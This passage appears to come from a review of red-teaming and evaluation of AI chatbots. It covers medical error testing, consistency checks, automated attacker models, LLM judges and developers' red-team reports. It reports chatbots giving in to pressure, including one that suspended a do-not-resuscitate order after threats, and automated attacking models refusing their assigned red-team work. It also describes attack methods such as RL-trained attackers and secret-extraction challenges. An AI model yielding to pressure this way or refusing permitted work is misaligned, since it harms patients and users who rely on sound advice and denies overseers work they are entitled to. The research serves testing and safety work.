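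Some experimental evidence comes from content moderation, though it is mostly about pictures and video. Zhang and colleagues list studies of blurring images, showing them in greyscale and muting sound. Kim and colleagues cite a finding that greyscale images reduced the strain on moderators without impairing their judgement, while heavy blurring made risks harder to assess. These methods would help very little in red teaming with text, because a red teamer cannot judge a blurred reply.

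*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) points out that when employers monitor red teamers' wellbeing, the monitoring can turn into surveillance, and the employer may be liable for what it discovers. The paper describes contact with people in similar roles as one of the most effective protections. Confidentiality agreements can make such contact harder, although Pendse and colleagues note that the agreements may cover only the faults a red teamer finds and not how she feels about the work.

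Automating more of the attacks would reduce people's exposure. But *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* warns that automation could make the remaining human work less visible, and so divert money from protecting the people who still do it.

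## Expert tests for wrong recommendations and inconsistent answers

Wrong advice is harder to spot than an insult because the text may contain no sign of the error. Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, asked GPT-4o what to do about a constipated child. It gave tips for a baby, including plenty of fluids such as water or a little diluted fruit juice. Babies under six months should not drink water, which can fatally disturb the balance of salts in their bodies.

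The user in this exchange is asking an ordinary question, not attacking the chatbot. The reply is polite and on topic, and a rater without medical training would probably pass it. The chatbot's own confidence doesn't help raters spot the error either. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated their confidence as high in all 23 cases where they failed to recognise an emergency.

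Testers who look for wrong recommendations and inconsistent answers need to know the right answer, but they don't need to act as adversaries. *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (2026) defines medical red teaming simply as systematic testing with challenging questions that matter for safety. The same approach suits other fields. A tribunal held Air Canada liable for an incorrect claim its chatbot made to a customer who had not tried to trick it. Someone who knew the airline's fare rules would have been best placed to catch the mistake.

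### Difficult questions from clinicians and engineers

*Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop where 80 people tested ChatGPT. Every table had at least one expert in clinical medicine and one in computer science. The clinicians contributed realistic cases, some of them ethically difficult, and the engineers suggested ways of asking that tend to expose weaknesses. Participants could use invented patient notes with the abbreviations and clutter of real ones. The organisers wanted hard questions that a doctor might ask, so they ruled out artificial commands such as telling the chatbot to be a racist doctor.

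The workshop's 376 questions were each put to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4 with internet access and, later, GPT-4o. Of the 1,504 replies, 303 (20.1%) were inappropriate. The rate was highest for GPT-3.5 (25.8%) and lowest for GPT-4 without internet access (16.5%). Reviewers could put a reply in more than one category.

| Category | What counts | Share of inappropriate replies |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination or inaccuracy | Any factual error, vagueness or misleading framing | 51% |
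| Bias | Discrimination or false stereotypes | 33% |
| Safety | Advice that could harm a patient who followed it | 24% |
| Privacy | Revealing who a patient is without good reason | 10% |

Some of the errors were easy for anyone to spot. For example, GPT-3.5 added the 280 days of a pregnancy to 1 September and got 30 November. Others took an expert some time to find, such as when GPT-4 cited three real scientific papers for its advice on a patient's joint pain, but none of them supported that advice.

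The phrasing of a request also affected the response. When asked directly whether it is acceptable to leave a patient's medical details in a public place, GPT-4 said no. But when a participant asked it for a letter announcing a brain cancer diagnosis, to be left in the lobby of the patient's office, it wrote the letter. A tester who asked only the direct question would have missed this privacy failure.

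Two medical students judged each reply, and a third settled disagreements. The paper doesn't report how often the first two agreed. This is a significant gap because, according to the paper, participants had different ideas of what was appropriate.

Chang, Farah and colleagues argue for continued testing after updates, also citing 81 questions that GPT-3.5 answered appropriately and at least one newer version did not. But by the paper's own counts, GPT-3.5 failed on 85 questions where at least one newer version succeeded. Each version answered each question only once, so some of these changes may be ordinary variation between attempts.

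### Ordinary questions from patients

Draelos and colleagues also call their study red teaming, but it is closer to error annotation, because the questions were ordinary and physicians marked defined faults in the answers. The researchers collected 222 questions that people commonly type into a search engine, such as how to treat a baby with a high fever. In late 2024, they pasted each question, with no further instructions, into the public versions of four chatbots.

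Fifteen physicians judged the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. They rated an answer "acceptable" if it was as good as a written answer from a qualified specialist, and otherwise "problematic". They rated 21.6% of answers problematic for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 27.5% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, 31.5% for GPT-4o and 43.2% for Llama. The share of answers that could harm a patient ranged from 5.0% for Claude to 13.5% for GPT-4o.

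Physicians also recorded what was wrong with each problematic answer. Besides being unsafe, an answer could contain false or outdated content, leave out something important, be badly written, or fail to ask about the patient's history. Failing to ask was the most common fault, and bad writing was the least common. When asked about a child who had swallowed a penny, for example, GPT-4o did not check that the object really was a penny and not a button battery, which can kill a child and needs urgent removal. Checking the answer against a list of facts it should contain could easily miss that it should have asked a question.

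Only one physician judged the four chatbots' answers to each question, so the study could not measure agreement between physicians. This weakens the percentages more than the comparison between chatbots, because a strict physician would have marked down all four.

The workshop's questions were mostly ones a doctor might ask, while the other study's came from patients. *Medical Red Teaming Protocol of Language Models* (2025) argues for testing both points of view, which makes sense because a doctor may notice a dangerous dose that a patient would take.

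### A test of models from 2026

Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, tested three chatbots that were publicly available in July 2026. They asked them 150 questions about breathing problems and lung disease, two thirds taken from patients' public enquiries and the rest written by the research team. A third of the questions were low-risk, a third moderate-risk, and a third described patients who needed emergency care.

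Before any chatbot answered, a panel of five clinicians wrote a standard for each question. Each standard listed what a complete answer had to contain, the warning signs, the level of care the patient needed and the errors that could cause harm. Two respiratory physicians practised on 70 other replies and then judged the answers independently, without knowing which chatbot had written them. A third physician settled the more serious disagreements.

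| First round of answers | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable, low-risk questions | 96% | 92% | 88% |
| Acceptable, moderate-risk questions | 90% | 84% | 76% |
| Acceptable, high-risk questions | 78% | 68% | 58% |
| Acceptable, all questions | 88.0% | 81.3% | 74.0% |
| Major safety error, all questions | 3.3% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Advice not urgent enough, high-risk questions | 8% | 16% | 22% |

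The last row is less certain than the others. Advice on a high-risk question cannot be too urgent, so every answer should fall into one of three categories: urgent enough, not urgent enough, or no mention of urgency. But by the study's counts, at least two answers from each chatbot fall into none of them.

Before any discussion, the two physicians reached a kappa of 0.86 on whether an answer was acceptable and 0.91 on major safety errors. This is very high for a medical judgement, probably in large part because the physicians could compare each answer with a written standard. The researchers had dropped ten candidate questions because they could not settle on a standard. The agreement therefore applies to questions that have a settled answer, and physicians would probably agree less about the others.

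The two studies of patients' questions covered different subjects and defined an acceptable answer differently, so the results do not show that chatbots have become safer since 2024.

### Testing a chatbot against itself

An expert can also look for answers that contradict each other. Suppose a traveller's calf has been swollen and sore since a long flight. He may have a blood clot, which could move to his lungs, so he should see a doctor today. A tester can ask a chatbot about his symptoms in five different ways and check whether the answers agree.

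| Step | What the tester does | What conflicting advice would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Asks in the same words in a new conversation | The advice varies by chance |
| Reword | Describes the same symptoms in other words | The advice depends on phrasing |
| Change an irrelevant detail | Gives the traveller a different name or job | The advice depends on something that should not matter |
| Push back | Says that the advice is overcautious, without giving new facts | The chatbot gives in to pressure |
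| Return later | Talks about something else, then asks again in the same conversation | The chatbot loses track of what it said |

The tester needs to repeat the original question several times before trying the other steps. Chatbots' word choice is usually partly random, so two answers to the same question can conflict. If 10% of answers conflict when the question is repeated and 10% conflict when it is reworded, there is no reason to think the rewording caused the conflicts.

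*Accuracy of a Commercial Large Language Model (ChatGPT) to Perform Disaster Triage* separates variation between runs of the same prompt ("repeatability") from variation between prompts ("reproducibility"). Five disaster physicians wrote nine prompts asking GPT-4 to decide how urgently a casualty needed treatment. A program combined each prompt with 391 simulated patients and ran every combination ten times, producing 35,190 decisions.

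Suppose the tester words the calf question in five ways. The advice in answers A to D is that the traveller should see a doctor today, and the advice in answer E is that he should wait a week. Five answers form ten pairs, and E conflicts with each of the other four, so 4 of the 10 pairs conflict. If the answers had split three to two, 6 pairs would conflict, which is the maximum for five answers with two kinds of advice.

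The conflict rate measures how many pairs of answers conflict, which can differ from the share of answers that are wrong. Here the rate is 40%, but only one of the five answers is wrong, and the tester needs medical knowledge to tell which one. If all five answers had told the traveller to wait a week, the conflict rate would have been zero even though every answer was dangerous.

The tester must also ignore differences that don't matter. "See a doctor today" and "Get that leg checked before this evening" are the same advice. Xiao and colleagues sensibly asked whether a difference could change what the patient does. Their physicians sorted pairs of answers into four groups: the same in every important respect, different only in wording or minor information, different enough to affect the patient's actions, and contradictory. The first two groups counted as consistent.

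### How often the advice changes

Xiao and colleagues asked each chatbot all 150 questions twice, in the same words and in separate conversations. The physicians compared the two answers side by side without knowing which chatbot had written them.

| Pairs of answers | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 141 | 134 | 127 |
| Different enough to affect what the patient does | 8 | 13 | 18 |
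| Contradictory | 1 | 3 | 5 |

In 48 of the 450 pairs (10.7%), the advice differed in some important way even though the patient had asked exactly the same thing. The two rounds were about ten days apart, so the companies' updates in between may explain some of the changes.

Most of this inconsistency doesn't show in the overall scores. Grok 4.1 had 111 acceptable answers in the first round and 108 in the second, but the kappa between the two rounds was only 0.59, which implies that about 24 questions got an acceptable answer in one round and an unacceptable one in the other. These changes mostly cancelled out in the total, but they matter to a patient, who gets only one of the two answers.

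Asking each question twice also misses a lot of inconsistency. If a chatbot gives the traveller the wrong advice one time in five, two attempts will produce conflicting answers only 32% of the time, compared with about 67% for five attempts. The number of questions with unstable answers is probably higher than the table shows.

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) studied how details that should not matter affect the recommendations of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026 to answer the public's health questions. They wrote 60 descriptions of patients and made 16 versions of each by varying the patient's race and sex, whether family or friends made a remark, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to care such as poor insurance. The chatbot had to choose one of four levels of care, from staying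 at home to going to the emergency department.

In half of the descriptions, two neighbouring levels were both reasonable. In these cases, the chatbot's choice shifted in 13.3% of answers when the description included a remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious", and in 3.3% when it didn't. The remark contained no medical information. However, 30 of the 32 shifted answers were still within the range physicians considered acceptable, so the result is stronger evidence that the chatbot is easily influenced than that patients would come to harm. Race and sex had no significant effect, though the study was too small to rule out an important one.

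One irrelevant detail had a much larger effect. When a patient with suicidal thoughts described only symptoms and history, a banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 versions, but it appeared in none when the description also included normal laboratory results. Chance can't explain this difference, and normal laboratory results do not make suicidal thoughts less dangerous. The recommended level of care was the same in both cases, so a tester who compared only the recommendations would have missed the change.

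There is less evidence about how chatbots respond to pushback. Chang, Farah and colleagues published a conversation in which a participant asked GPT-3.5 to act as the doctor of an 89-year-old man with lung cancer who had refused resuscitation. Posing as the man's child, the participant demanded that the doctor reverse this decision. The chatbot first said it would review the case. When the participant wrote that the father could die that night and threatened to sue the hospital, it said it would suspend the do-not-resuscitate order until the next day. The second message contained no new evidence about what the patient wanted or whether he was able to decide.

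To measure how often a chatbot gives in like this, a tester would have to challenge both right and wrong answers. If testers challenged only right answers, a chatbot that never changed its answers would get a perfect score, even though it would also never correct its mistakes. The airline could test its assistant on refund rules. In some conversations, the assistant correctly refuses a refund on a Light fare and the tester insists that someone on the phone promised one. The assistant should still refuse. In others, the assistant has wrongly refused a refund on a flexible fare and the tester says the refusal must be a mistake. The assistant should then correct its answer.

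### Whether hard questions exaggerate the risk

Expert testers choose difficult cases, so critics can fairly object that most people ask easier questions. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their mix of questions does not reflect what patients ask.

Suppose that of every 100 real questions about breathing problems, 90 are low-risk, 8 moderate-risk and 2 high-risk. At the acceptance rates in the first table, about 5% of ChatGPT-5.5's answers would be unacceptable, instead of 12%. But someone with a high-risk question would have a 22% chance of getting an unacceptable answer. A test with only 2 high-risk questions in 100 would reveal very little about that chance, which is why the researchers included 50.

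A few difficult cases can also dominate a result. Ramaswamy and colleagues report that ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough for 52% of emergencies. That figure covers 64 answers about only two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and the asthma case produced 28 of the 33 errors. In an additional test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, the chatbot made no such errors in 128 answers, so the rate over all six conditions would be 17%. The 52% is better evidence of a weakness with emergencies that are still developing than of how the chatbot handles emergencies in general.

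A test's format may matter as much as the difficulty of its cases. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, criticise the ChatGPT Health study for making the chatbot choose a letter from A to D and not letting it ask questions. They tested other models because ChatGPT Health was not available in Australia. On an asthma case of their own, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in only 4 of 25 attempts when it had to pick a letter, but in all 25 when it could answer freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 of 25 to all 25. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

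On the original study's cases, the effect was reversed. For its four descriptions of emergencies, six models gave advice that was not urgent enough in 17% of answers with the original prompt and in 50% when they answered freely. Much of this difference comes from the scale, which has no option between "go to the emergency department now" and "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours". Every free answer counted as an error had told the patient to get care the same day. A test's format can therefore make a chatbot look more or less dangerous than it is.

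The two teams also disagree about how real conversations would differ from the tests. Ramaswamy and colleagues consider their test lenient because real patients leave out symptoms that the test descriptions included. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply that a chatbot can ask a real patient for more information, and that in 60% of the free answers the advice depended on something the patient was to check or report. Both points are reasonable, but single-message tests cannot show which effect is larger.

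Easy questions also produce failures, which is the best reply to the objection about hard ones. Draelos and colleagues used everyday questions in plain language, and at least 5% of each chatbot's answers were unsafe. They estimate that this rate would produce more than two million unsafe answers a month in the United States, where 43 million people ask chatbots medical questions at least monthly. That estimate goes further than the evidence allows, because the researchers chose questions asking for advice, since those carry the most risk, and took them from search engines, since no collection of real questions to chatbots was available.

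It is also unclear how much worse the chatbots are than doctors. Draelos and colleagues believe that doctors give unsafe answers far less than 5% of the time, because they know the patient and can see the medical record. But no doctors answered the 222 questions in the study, so it has no human error rate to compare with the chatbots'.

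## Human testers compared with automated attackers and judges

Human testers are slow and expensive, so developers would like language models to do more of the testing. A model can replace the person who writes the attacks or the person who judges the replies. These tasks need different skills, so a model may be good at one and poor at the other.

### A language model that wrote the questions

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind used one language model to attack another. The attacker wrote questions that could open a conversation, and a chatbot built on DeepMind's model Gopher answered them. A classifier, software that sorts text into categories, labeled each answer as offensive or not. At first the researchers prompted the attacker for a list of questions. It wrote half a million, and 18,444 of them (3.7%) got offensive answers,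 which nobody had to find by hand.

The researchers then trained the attacker by rewarding it for getting offensive answers. Its success rate rose above 40%, but 78% of its questions contained the same word because it repeated one approach that worked. With a setting that kept the attacker closer to its original behaviour, its questions were about as varied as those written by people and about as likely to get an offensive answer.

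Perez and colleagues gave the Gopher chatbot 2,598 opening questions from conversations in which crowdworkers had attacked chatbots for Xu and colleagues in 2020. Of these questions, 36% were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of the untrained automated attacker's questions and at most 19% of the trained attacker's. Perez and colleagues conclude that people and automated attackers complement each other because they focus on different failures.

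The percentages describe the questions, not the failures, so they support this conclusion only indirectly. Still, a chatbot that answers an insult with an insult has a different fault from one that insults a user who asked something innocent, and the second fault is worse for an airline whose passengers are mostly polite.

The comparison was unfair to the crowdworkers, who had written their questions for other chatbots, while the attacker was trained against the Gopher chatbot itself. The crowdworkers could also build up to an attack over about 14 messages, but the comparison used only their first questions. The classifier that rewarded the attacker during training also measured its success, the same weakness as in Anthropic's results for its RLHF models.

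### People and programs on the same systems

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, compared manual and automated attacks on the same systems. They analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a public platform with 30 challenges such as getting a chatbot to reveal a secret. Software confirms each success, so no rater has to decide whether an attack worked. The researchers work for Dreadnode, the company that runs Crucible.

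Users could type into a chat window or write a program to send their messages. The researchers inferred each user's method from the number, timing and content of the messages.

| | By hand | With a program |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attempted challenges that users solved | 47.6% | 69.5% |
| Average number of attempts per session | 8.0 | 472.5 |
| Median time to a solution | 1.5 min | 11.6 min |

Programs had a higher success rate than people in 25 of the 30 challenges, although some of these comparisons include only one or two successes by program. When people succeeded by hand, they were usually much faster. Mulla and colleagues report a 5.2-fold difference, but their medians imply a difference of nearly eightfold.

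Users chose their own methods, so we can't tell from the figures how much the programs themselves helped. People who write programs are probably skilled and determined, whereas the failed manual attempts include anyone who tries three messages and leaves. The researchers also point out that nobody writes a program for a challenge they can solve in a minute, which would make manual solutions look fast.

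"Automated" is a loose term here as well, since people had to decide what the programs should try. The 69.5% success rate covers 347 cases, and in 187 of them the user also worked by hand. These mixed cases succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for the purely automated ones. Mulla and colleagues nevertheless recommend combining human creativity with automation. They could still be right, because some users may have switched methods only after the first one failed.

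People attacked models with added defences more successfully than a combination of automated attacks did, according to a review of the study quoted in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026). People succeeded far more often against two of the three defences in the review, and somewhat more often against the third. A reviewer's summary is weaker evidence than the study itself would be.

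The two results can both be right, because Crucible's users could rewrite their programs for each challenge, while developers of a defence may have prepared for the specific ready-made attacks used against it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) adds that human competitors range from experts to beginners, and that automated methods often make orders of magnitude more attempts than humans do.

Chouldechova and colleagues also measured how far repetition alone can raise a success rate. They sent 160 supposedly harmful requests, undisguised, to an older model, Llama 2, 50 times each. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. An earlier study with a different judge had reported 31% for a single try. An attack program that makes 50 attempts per request should therefore have to beat about 83% to show that its strategy works better than repetition.

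Extra attempts also cost less when a program makes them. Anthropic's crowdsourced attacks cost at least $1.50 each on average, whereas another automated attempt costs only the computing. Someone still has to build the program, and Mulla and colleagues report time and attempts but not monetary costs.

### Whether automated attacks find new faults

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI write in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that earlier automated methods usually produced either varied attacks or successful ones, but not both. They had a language model generate a wide range of attack goals, then trained an attacker with extra reward for attacks that differed from its previous ones. The resulting attacks were considerably more varied than those of earlier methods and still worked well.

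Attackers can still have difficulty with goals they have not trained on. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports these success rates:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Goals used in training | 33.9% | 85% |
| New goals | 20.9% | 29.4% |

Training made the successful attacks slightly less varied on average. A reward for variety helped in some runs, but in others the attacker performed very poorly. If the airline trained an attacker to obtain refund promises, it should not expect that attacker to find that the assistant invents a fee for pushchairs.

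People can also contribute ideas and leave the attacking to software. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) presents a program that chooses from a library of attack strategies. Its success rate was 75% with strategies devised by people, 78% with strategies proposed by a language model, and 82% with both. Elsewhere the paper gives the combined figure as 86%, so the benefit of using both sources is uncertain but probably modest.

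### Automated judges of conversations

In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis*, Finch, Paek and Choi (2023) tested whether ChatGPT could apply nine of the ABC-Eval behaviour labels. They compared its labels with two sets of human labels for the same 1,634 replies.

Like percentage agreement, accuracy (the share of correct labels) can be high when faults are rare, even if the judge finds none of them. ChatGPT's labels for false facts were correct 90.3% of the time, but a judge that never marked a false fact would have been correct more than 92% of the time.

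The researchers therefore also report F1, which ignores replies that neither side marked. F1 is twice the number of shared marks divided by the total number of marks on both sides. The airline's two raters, who each marked five hallucinations and agreed on two, would have an F1 of 4/10, or 40%. The scores for the eight labels that describe faults were as follows.

| Fault | Two people | ChatGPT and people |
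|---|---|---|
| False fact | 67.8% | 41.0% |
| Ignoring the user | 61.6% | 24.9% |
| Repetition | 58.7% | 32.9% |
| Violation of common sense | 55.6% | 34.9% |
| Irrelevance | 54.3% | 40.6% |
| Lack of empathy | 51.5% | 26.6% |
| Contradicting the user | 48.8% | 18.6% |
| Self-contradiction | 44.3% | 20.7% |

Labeling a conversation with ChatGPT cost about 2 cents per label, compared with between 29 cents and $1.96 for people. But ChatGPT applied some labels far too often, marking 696 replies as ignoring the user where people marked 170.

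Finch and colleagues also read ChatGPT's explanations for 40 disagreements per label. The most common problem, at 23%, was a lack of knowledge about ordinary human experience. For example, ChatGPT did not flag an error when a bot wished someone a wonderful trip just after they had said they had no trip planned. It also failed to account for earlier messages and applied the label definitions too loosely. ChatGPT was less accurate when given the examples that had helped human raters learn the labels.

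That version of ChatGPT is long obsolete. Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2025), in *MEDAL*, tested newer judges in six languages. They had two language models play users and eight others play chatbots, and kept 35,927 conversations after removing malformed ones. GPT-4.1 labelled them all, and the researchers used its labels to pick 600 conversations with a mix of faults for ten trained annotators to label by hand. German and Spanish had one annotator each, and the other languages had two.

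Across the four languages with two annotators, the annotators agreed on average just over 95% of the time about both false statements and unsafe replies. Their agreement about repetition ranged from 74% in Portuguese to 97% in French. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.74 to 0.84 for false statements but only 0.28 to 0.40 for repetition. The annotators could look facts up, which probably helped them agree about false statements.

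In tests, twelve automated judges, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini and DeepSeek, were about as good as people at recognising that a conversation did not have a particular fault. They also came close to people in detecting false statements. But even the best judges had an F1 below 40% for detecting lack of empathy and lack of common sense, well short of the human annotators. In one conversation, a chatbot suggested using a spatula or a bread knife to get spilled coffee off a keyboard. A person sees at once that this is bad advice, although nothing in its wording signals a fault.

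The design could make judges look better or worse than they are. GPT-4.1 helped choose the conversations, so faults it could not detect were less likely to get into the test. But the simulated users seldom complained about bad replies, and a real user's complaint would give a judge a useful clue.

### A judge of refusals

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) presents a taxonomy of how language models refuse harmful requests. Raters first record whether the model did what the user asked fully, partly or not at all. If it did not, they record the reason it gave (inability, policy, ethics or none). They then label the phrasing, for example whether the refusal includes an apology, sympathy or criticism of the request.

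Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies and settled their disagreements, and GPT-5.5 labelled the same replies. Cohen's kappa was as follows.

| Label | Between the two researchers | GPT-5.5 against the settled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model complied | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Reason for refusing | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Features of the phrasing, on average | 0.95 | 0.76 |

GPT-5.5 did very well on features with obvious wording, such as apologies (0.93). It did worse at deciding whether a refusal supplied a safer alternative (0.61) and whether it implied that the user should do something else (0.59). The human scores are probably higher than outsiders would achieve, because the team had refined the definitions in three rounds of trial labelling.

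Li and colleagues then had GPT-5.5 label 3,200 replies from 16 models. They conclude that models soften their refusals mainly by offering or supplying safer alternatives. GPT-5.5 detected offers reliably (0.92), but its label for supplied alternatives was one of its weaker ones, so that part of the conclusion is less well supported.

### Why agreement with people is not enough

Developers often defend an automated judge by showing that it agrees with raters as well as the raters agree with each other. In *Soda-Eval*, Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie (2024) found this for GPT-4. Five people scored 100 replies from 1 to 5, and their individual scores had an average correlation of 0.75 with the group's mean. GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.73 with that mean. GPT-4 cost about one cent per reply, compared with an estimated 30 cents for a person.

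But a judge can agree with human raters and still miss the same errors. Suppose 100 of the airline's replies include ten hallucinations. Five sound odd, and the other five confidently state a wrong baggage rule. Two raters and the judge all mark the odd ones and miss the rest. Their labels agree perfectly but give an error rate of 5% instead of 10%.

Automated judges quite likely miss some of the same errors as human raters. Hosking and colleagues' raters missed most of the errors in assertive replies, and a model trained on ratings from people like them could learn to overlook those errors too. A judge also has the same handicap as a human rater if neither can see the policy text.

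If the airline treats its raters' labels as correct, a judge that found all ten hallucinations would appear to have raised five false alarms. The airline might then reject it and keep the judge that missed half of the hallucinations.

Agreement is even less informative if the raters have seen the judge's work. When Mendonça and colleagues showed their five raters the faults that GPT-4 had found, the raters mostly lowered their scores, and the correlation between their mean scores and GPT-4's rose from 0.73 to 0.82. The raters may have noticed real faults they had overlooked, or they may simply have deferred to the list, but the experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

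To find out what an automated judge misses, the airline needs better labels than its raters usually produce. It could give experts more time and the policy text, or plant errors itself so that it knows where they are.

### Correcting an automated error rate

Testers can also use a small set of carefully labelled replies to correct the judge's results. Suppose the judge marks hallucinations in 8% of 10,000 replies from the airline's new assistant. Experts have already checked 400 replies from the old assistant and found hallucinations in 40. The judge marks 30 of these 40, a detection rate of 75%, and 18 of the other 360, a false-alarm rate of 5%.

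The correction for attack success rates, which statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen estimator, also works here. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives its derivation. The new assistant's corrected hallucination rate is (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.75 − 0.05), or about 4.3%, roughly half the rate based on the judge's marks alone. About 480 of the judge's 800 marks are false alarms, because even a 5% false-alarm rate produces many marks when nearly all replies are correct.

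The corrected figure is still rough because the experts' set has only 360 correct replies. The real false-alarm rate could easily be 3%, which would make the corrected rate 6.9%, or 7%, which would make it 1.5%. The airline would need to have many more correct replies checked to narrow this range.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the formula becomes unstable if the judge can barely tell good replies from bad ones. If the judge marked 30% of hallucinations and 20% of correct replies as hallucinations, the denominator would be only 0.1. A one-percentage-point change in the measured rate would then move the corrected rate by ten points. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the method assumes the judge does better than random guessing.

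The airline has also assumed that the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on both assistants, which can be false. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two automated judges often misclassified one Claude model's safe replies as harmful but rarely did so with other models. Researchers sometimes have to make this kind of assumption anyway. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), an automated judge classified 65,704 pairs of comments on scientific papers as similar or not. The researchers corrected its results using a labelled set that contained no pairs in which people had written both comments, and they acknowledge that they did not test whether the judge's error rates were the same for those pairs.

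The airline can avoid the assumption by having experts label a random sample of the new assistant's replies. Suppose the experts mark 4.5% of the sample and the judge marks 8.5% of the same replies. The judge's figure is 4 points too high, so the airline subtracts 4 points from the judge's 8% for all 10,000 replies and gets 4%. If the judge usually agrees with the experts, this estimate is more precise than one based on the experts' sample alone. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* examines a refined version of this method. However, experts must label a new sample for every new version of the assistant.

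### Work that still needs people

*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) proposes dividing the work into tasks for software alone, tasks for people helped by software, and tasks for people alone. For the airline, software is well suited to repeating known attacks after every update, trying thousands of variations and making a first check of replies against the policy text.

The case for keeping human testers is strongest in judging. People have to define what counts as a refund promise and label the replies used to check the automated judge. They should also judge empathy and common sense, where the automated judges did worst, and confirm any serious failure before the airline acts on it.

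Human attackers are most useful for exploring areas that nobody has tested before. Automated attackers do best on goals their developers have already set, and they may refuse some of the work, as the attacking model sometimes did in Feffer and colleagues' simulation. Many practitioners also do not yet trust automated tools. Of the 15 red teamers Ren and colleagues interviewed by 2025, 11 had high hopes for such tools but did not rely on the ones available.

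## What developers' reports and deployed systems show

After people or programs test a system, its developer has to decide whether to release it, repair it first or hold it back. Papers from OpenAI and Microsoft describe how testers' findings inform that decision. Cases from released chatbots show which faults can still reach users.

### From a finding to a release decision

OpenAI has had outside experts test its major models since 2022, when it launched the image generator DALL-E 2. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how this worked up to the o1 models of 2024. OpenAI's staff generally choose the first areas to test, because they have an idea of where a new model will have improved. The outside experts then narrow or widen the list. They usually report each finding in a set format, which may include the conversation,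 the kind of harm, a risk rating and the reasons for it.

The staff next ask whether an existing policy covers the finding. If so, they decide whether the reply broke it. If not, they must either write a new policy or change how they want the model to behave. For example, testers who talked to GPT-4o found that it sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's own voice. A fraudster could exploit this, and nobody expects it from an assistant with a preset voice. OpenAI added safeguards and a test that detects departures from the preset voice.

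Where possible, OpenAI turns findings into automated tests. Testers of DALL-E 3 found gaps in its protection against misleading, sexually explicit and self-harm images. For some of these areas, GPT-4 wrote many more requests modelled on the testers' own, and a classifier checked whether the system refused or sufficiently rewrote each one. OpenAI can easily repeat such a test on later versions, but it covers only variations on what the testers had already thought of.

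Ahmad and colleagues also explain that results depend on which version of the system testers get. Testing an early model without safeguards can reveal risks while there is still time to act on them, but some of the faults it finds will be gone by release. A nearly finished system is closer to what users will get, though it may lack the monitoring that protects the live product. Only the live product has every protection, but users may already have encountered its faults by the time it is tested.

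Microsoft's internal red team had carried out over 80 operations covering more than 100 products by October 2024, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). The red team only identifies risks, leaving repairs to the teams that build the products. For its Phi-3 language models, Microsoft alternated between attack and repair over several rounds, which is sensible because a repair can introduce a new fault.

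The team poses as innocent users as well as attackers. In one operation, red teamers played people in distress, such as someone who had lost a relative or was thinking of self-harm, and watched how a chatbot responded over several messages. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful reply to an innocent user is probably worse than the same reply to an attacker, and note that most AI safety research assumes an attacker.

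They also explain why a harmful reply is harder to act on than an ordinary security flaw. Engineers can usually reproduce a security flaw, explain it and judge its severity. After one harmful reply, the red team may not know how often the same message would produce another, why it worked, or whether other people would call the reply harmful, so anyone deciding whether to approve a release from that one transcript has to guess.

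### What the reports leave out

Neither paper reports how many people took part in each exercise, how long they worked or what share of their findings led to repairs, and neither describes a finding that stopped a release. Only one of Microsoft's five case studies includes a repair, and the fault was an outdated piece of video software, not anything the AI model had written. In another case, the team generated 50 images for each description of people at work to see whether an image generator would show bosses as men and secretaries as women. The paper includes four of the images but doesn't report how often this happened.

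Both papers are overviews, and OpenAI puts details of individual launches in documents called system cards. But Ahmad and colleagues' list of what a developer might disclose is modest even for a system card. It consists of the versions tested, the test dates, the areas covered, the testers' backgrounds, and selected examples that influenced a decision. A developer could publish all of this without disclosing the faults it knew about and decided to accept, which a customer such as the airline would most want to know about.

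Some secrecy is justified, because publishing a working attack helps people misuse the system. But this doesn't justify withholding the number of attempted attacks or the number of serious faults still unfixed at release.

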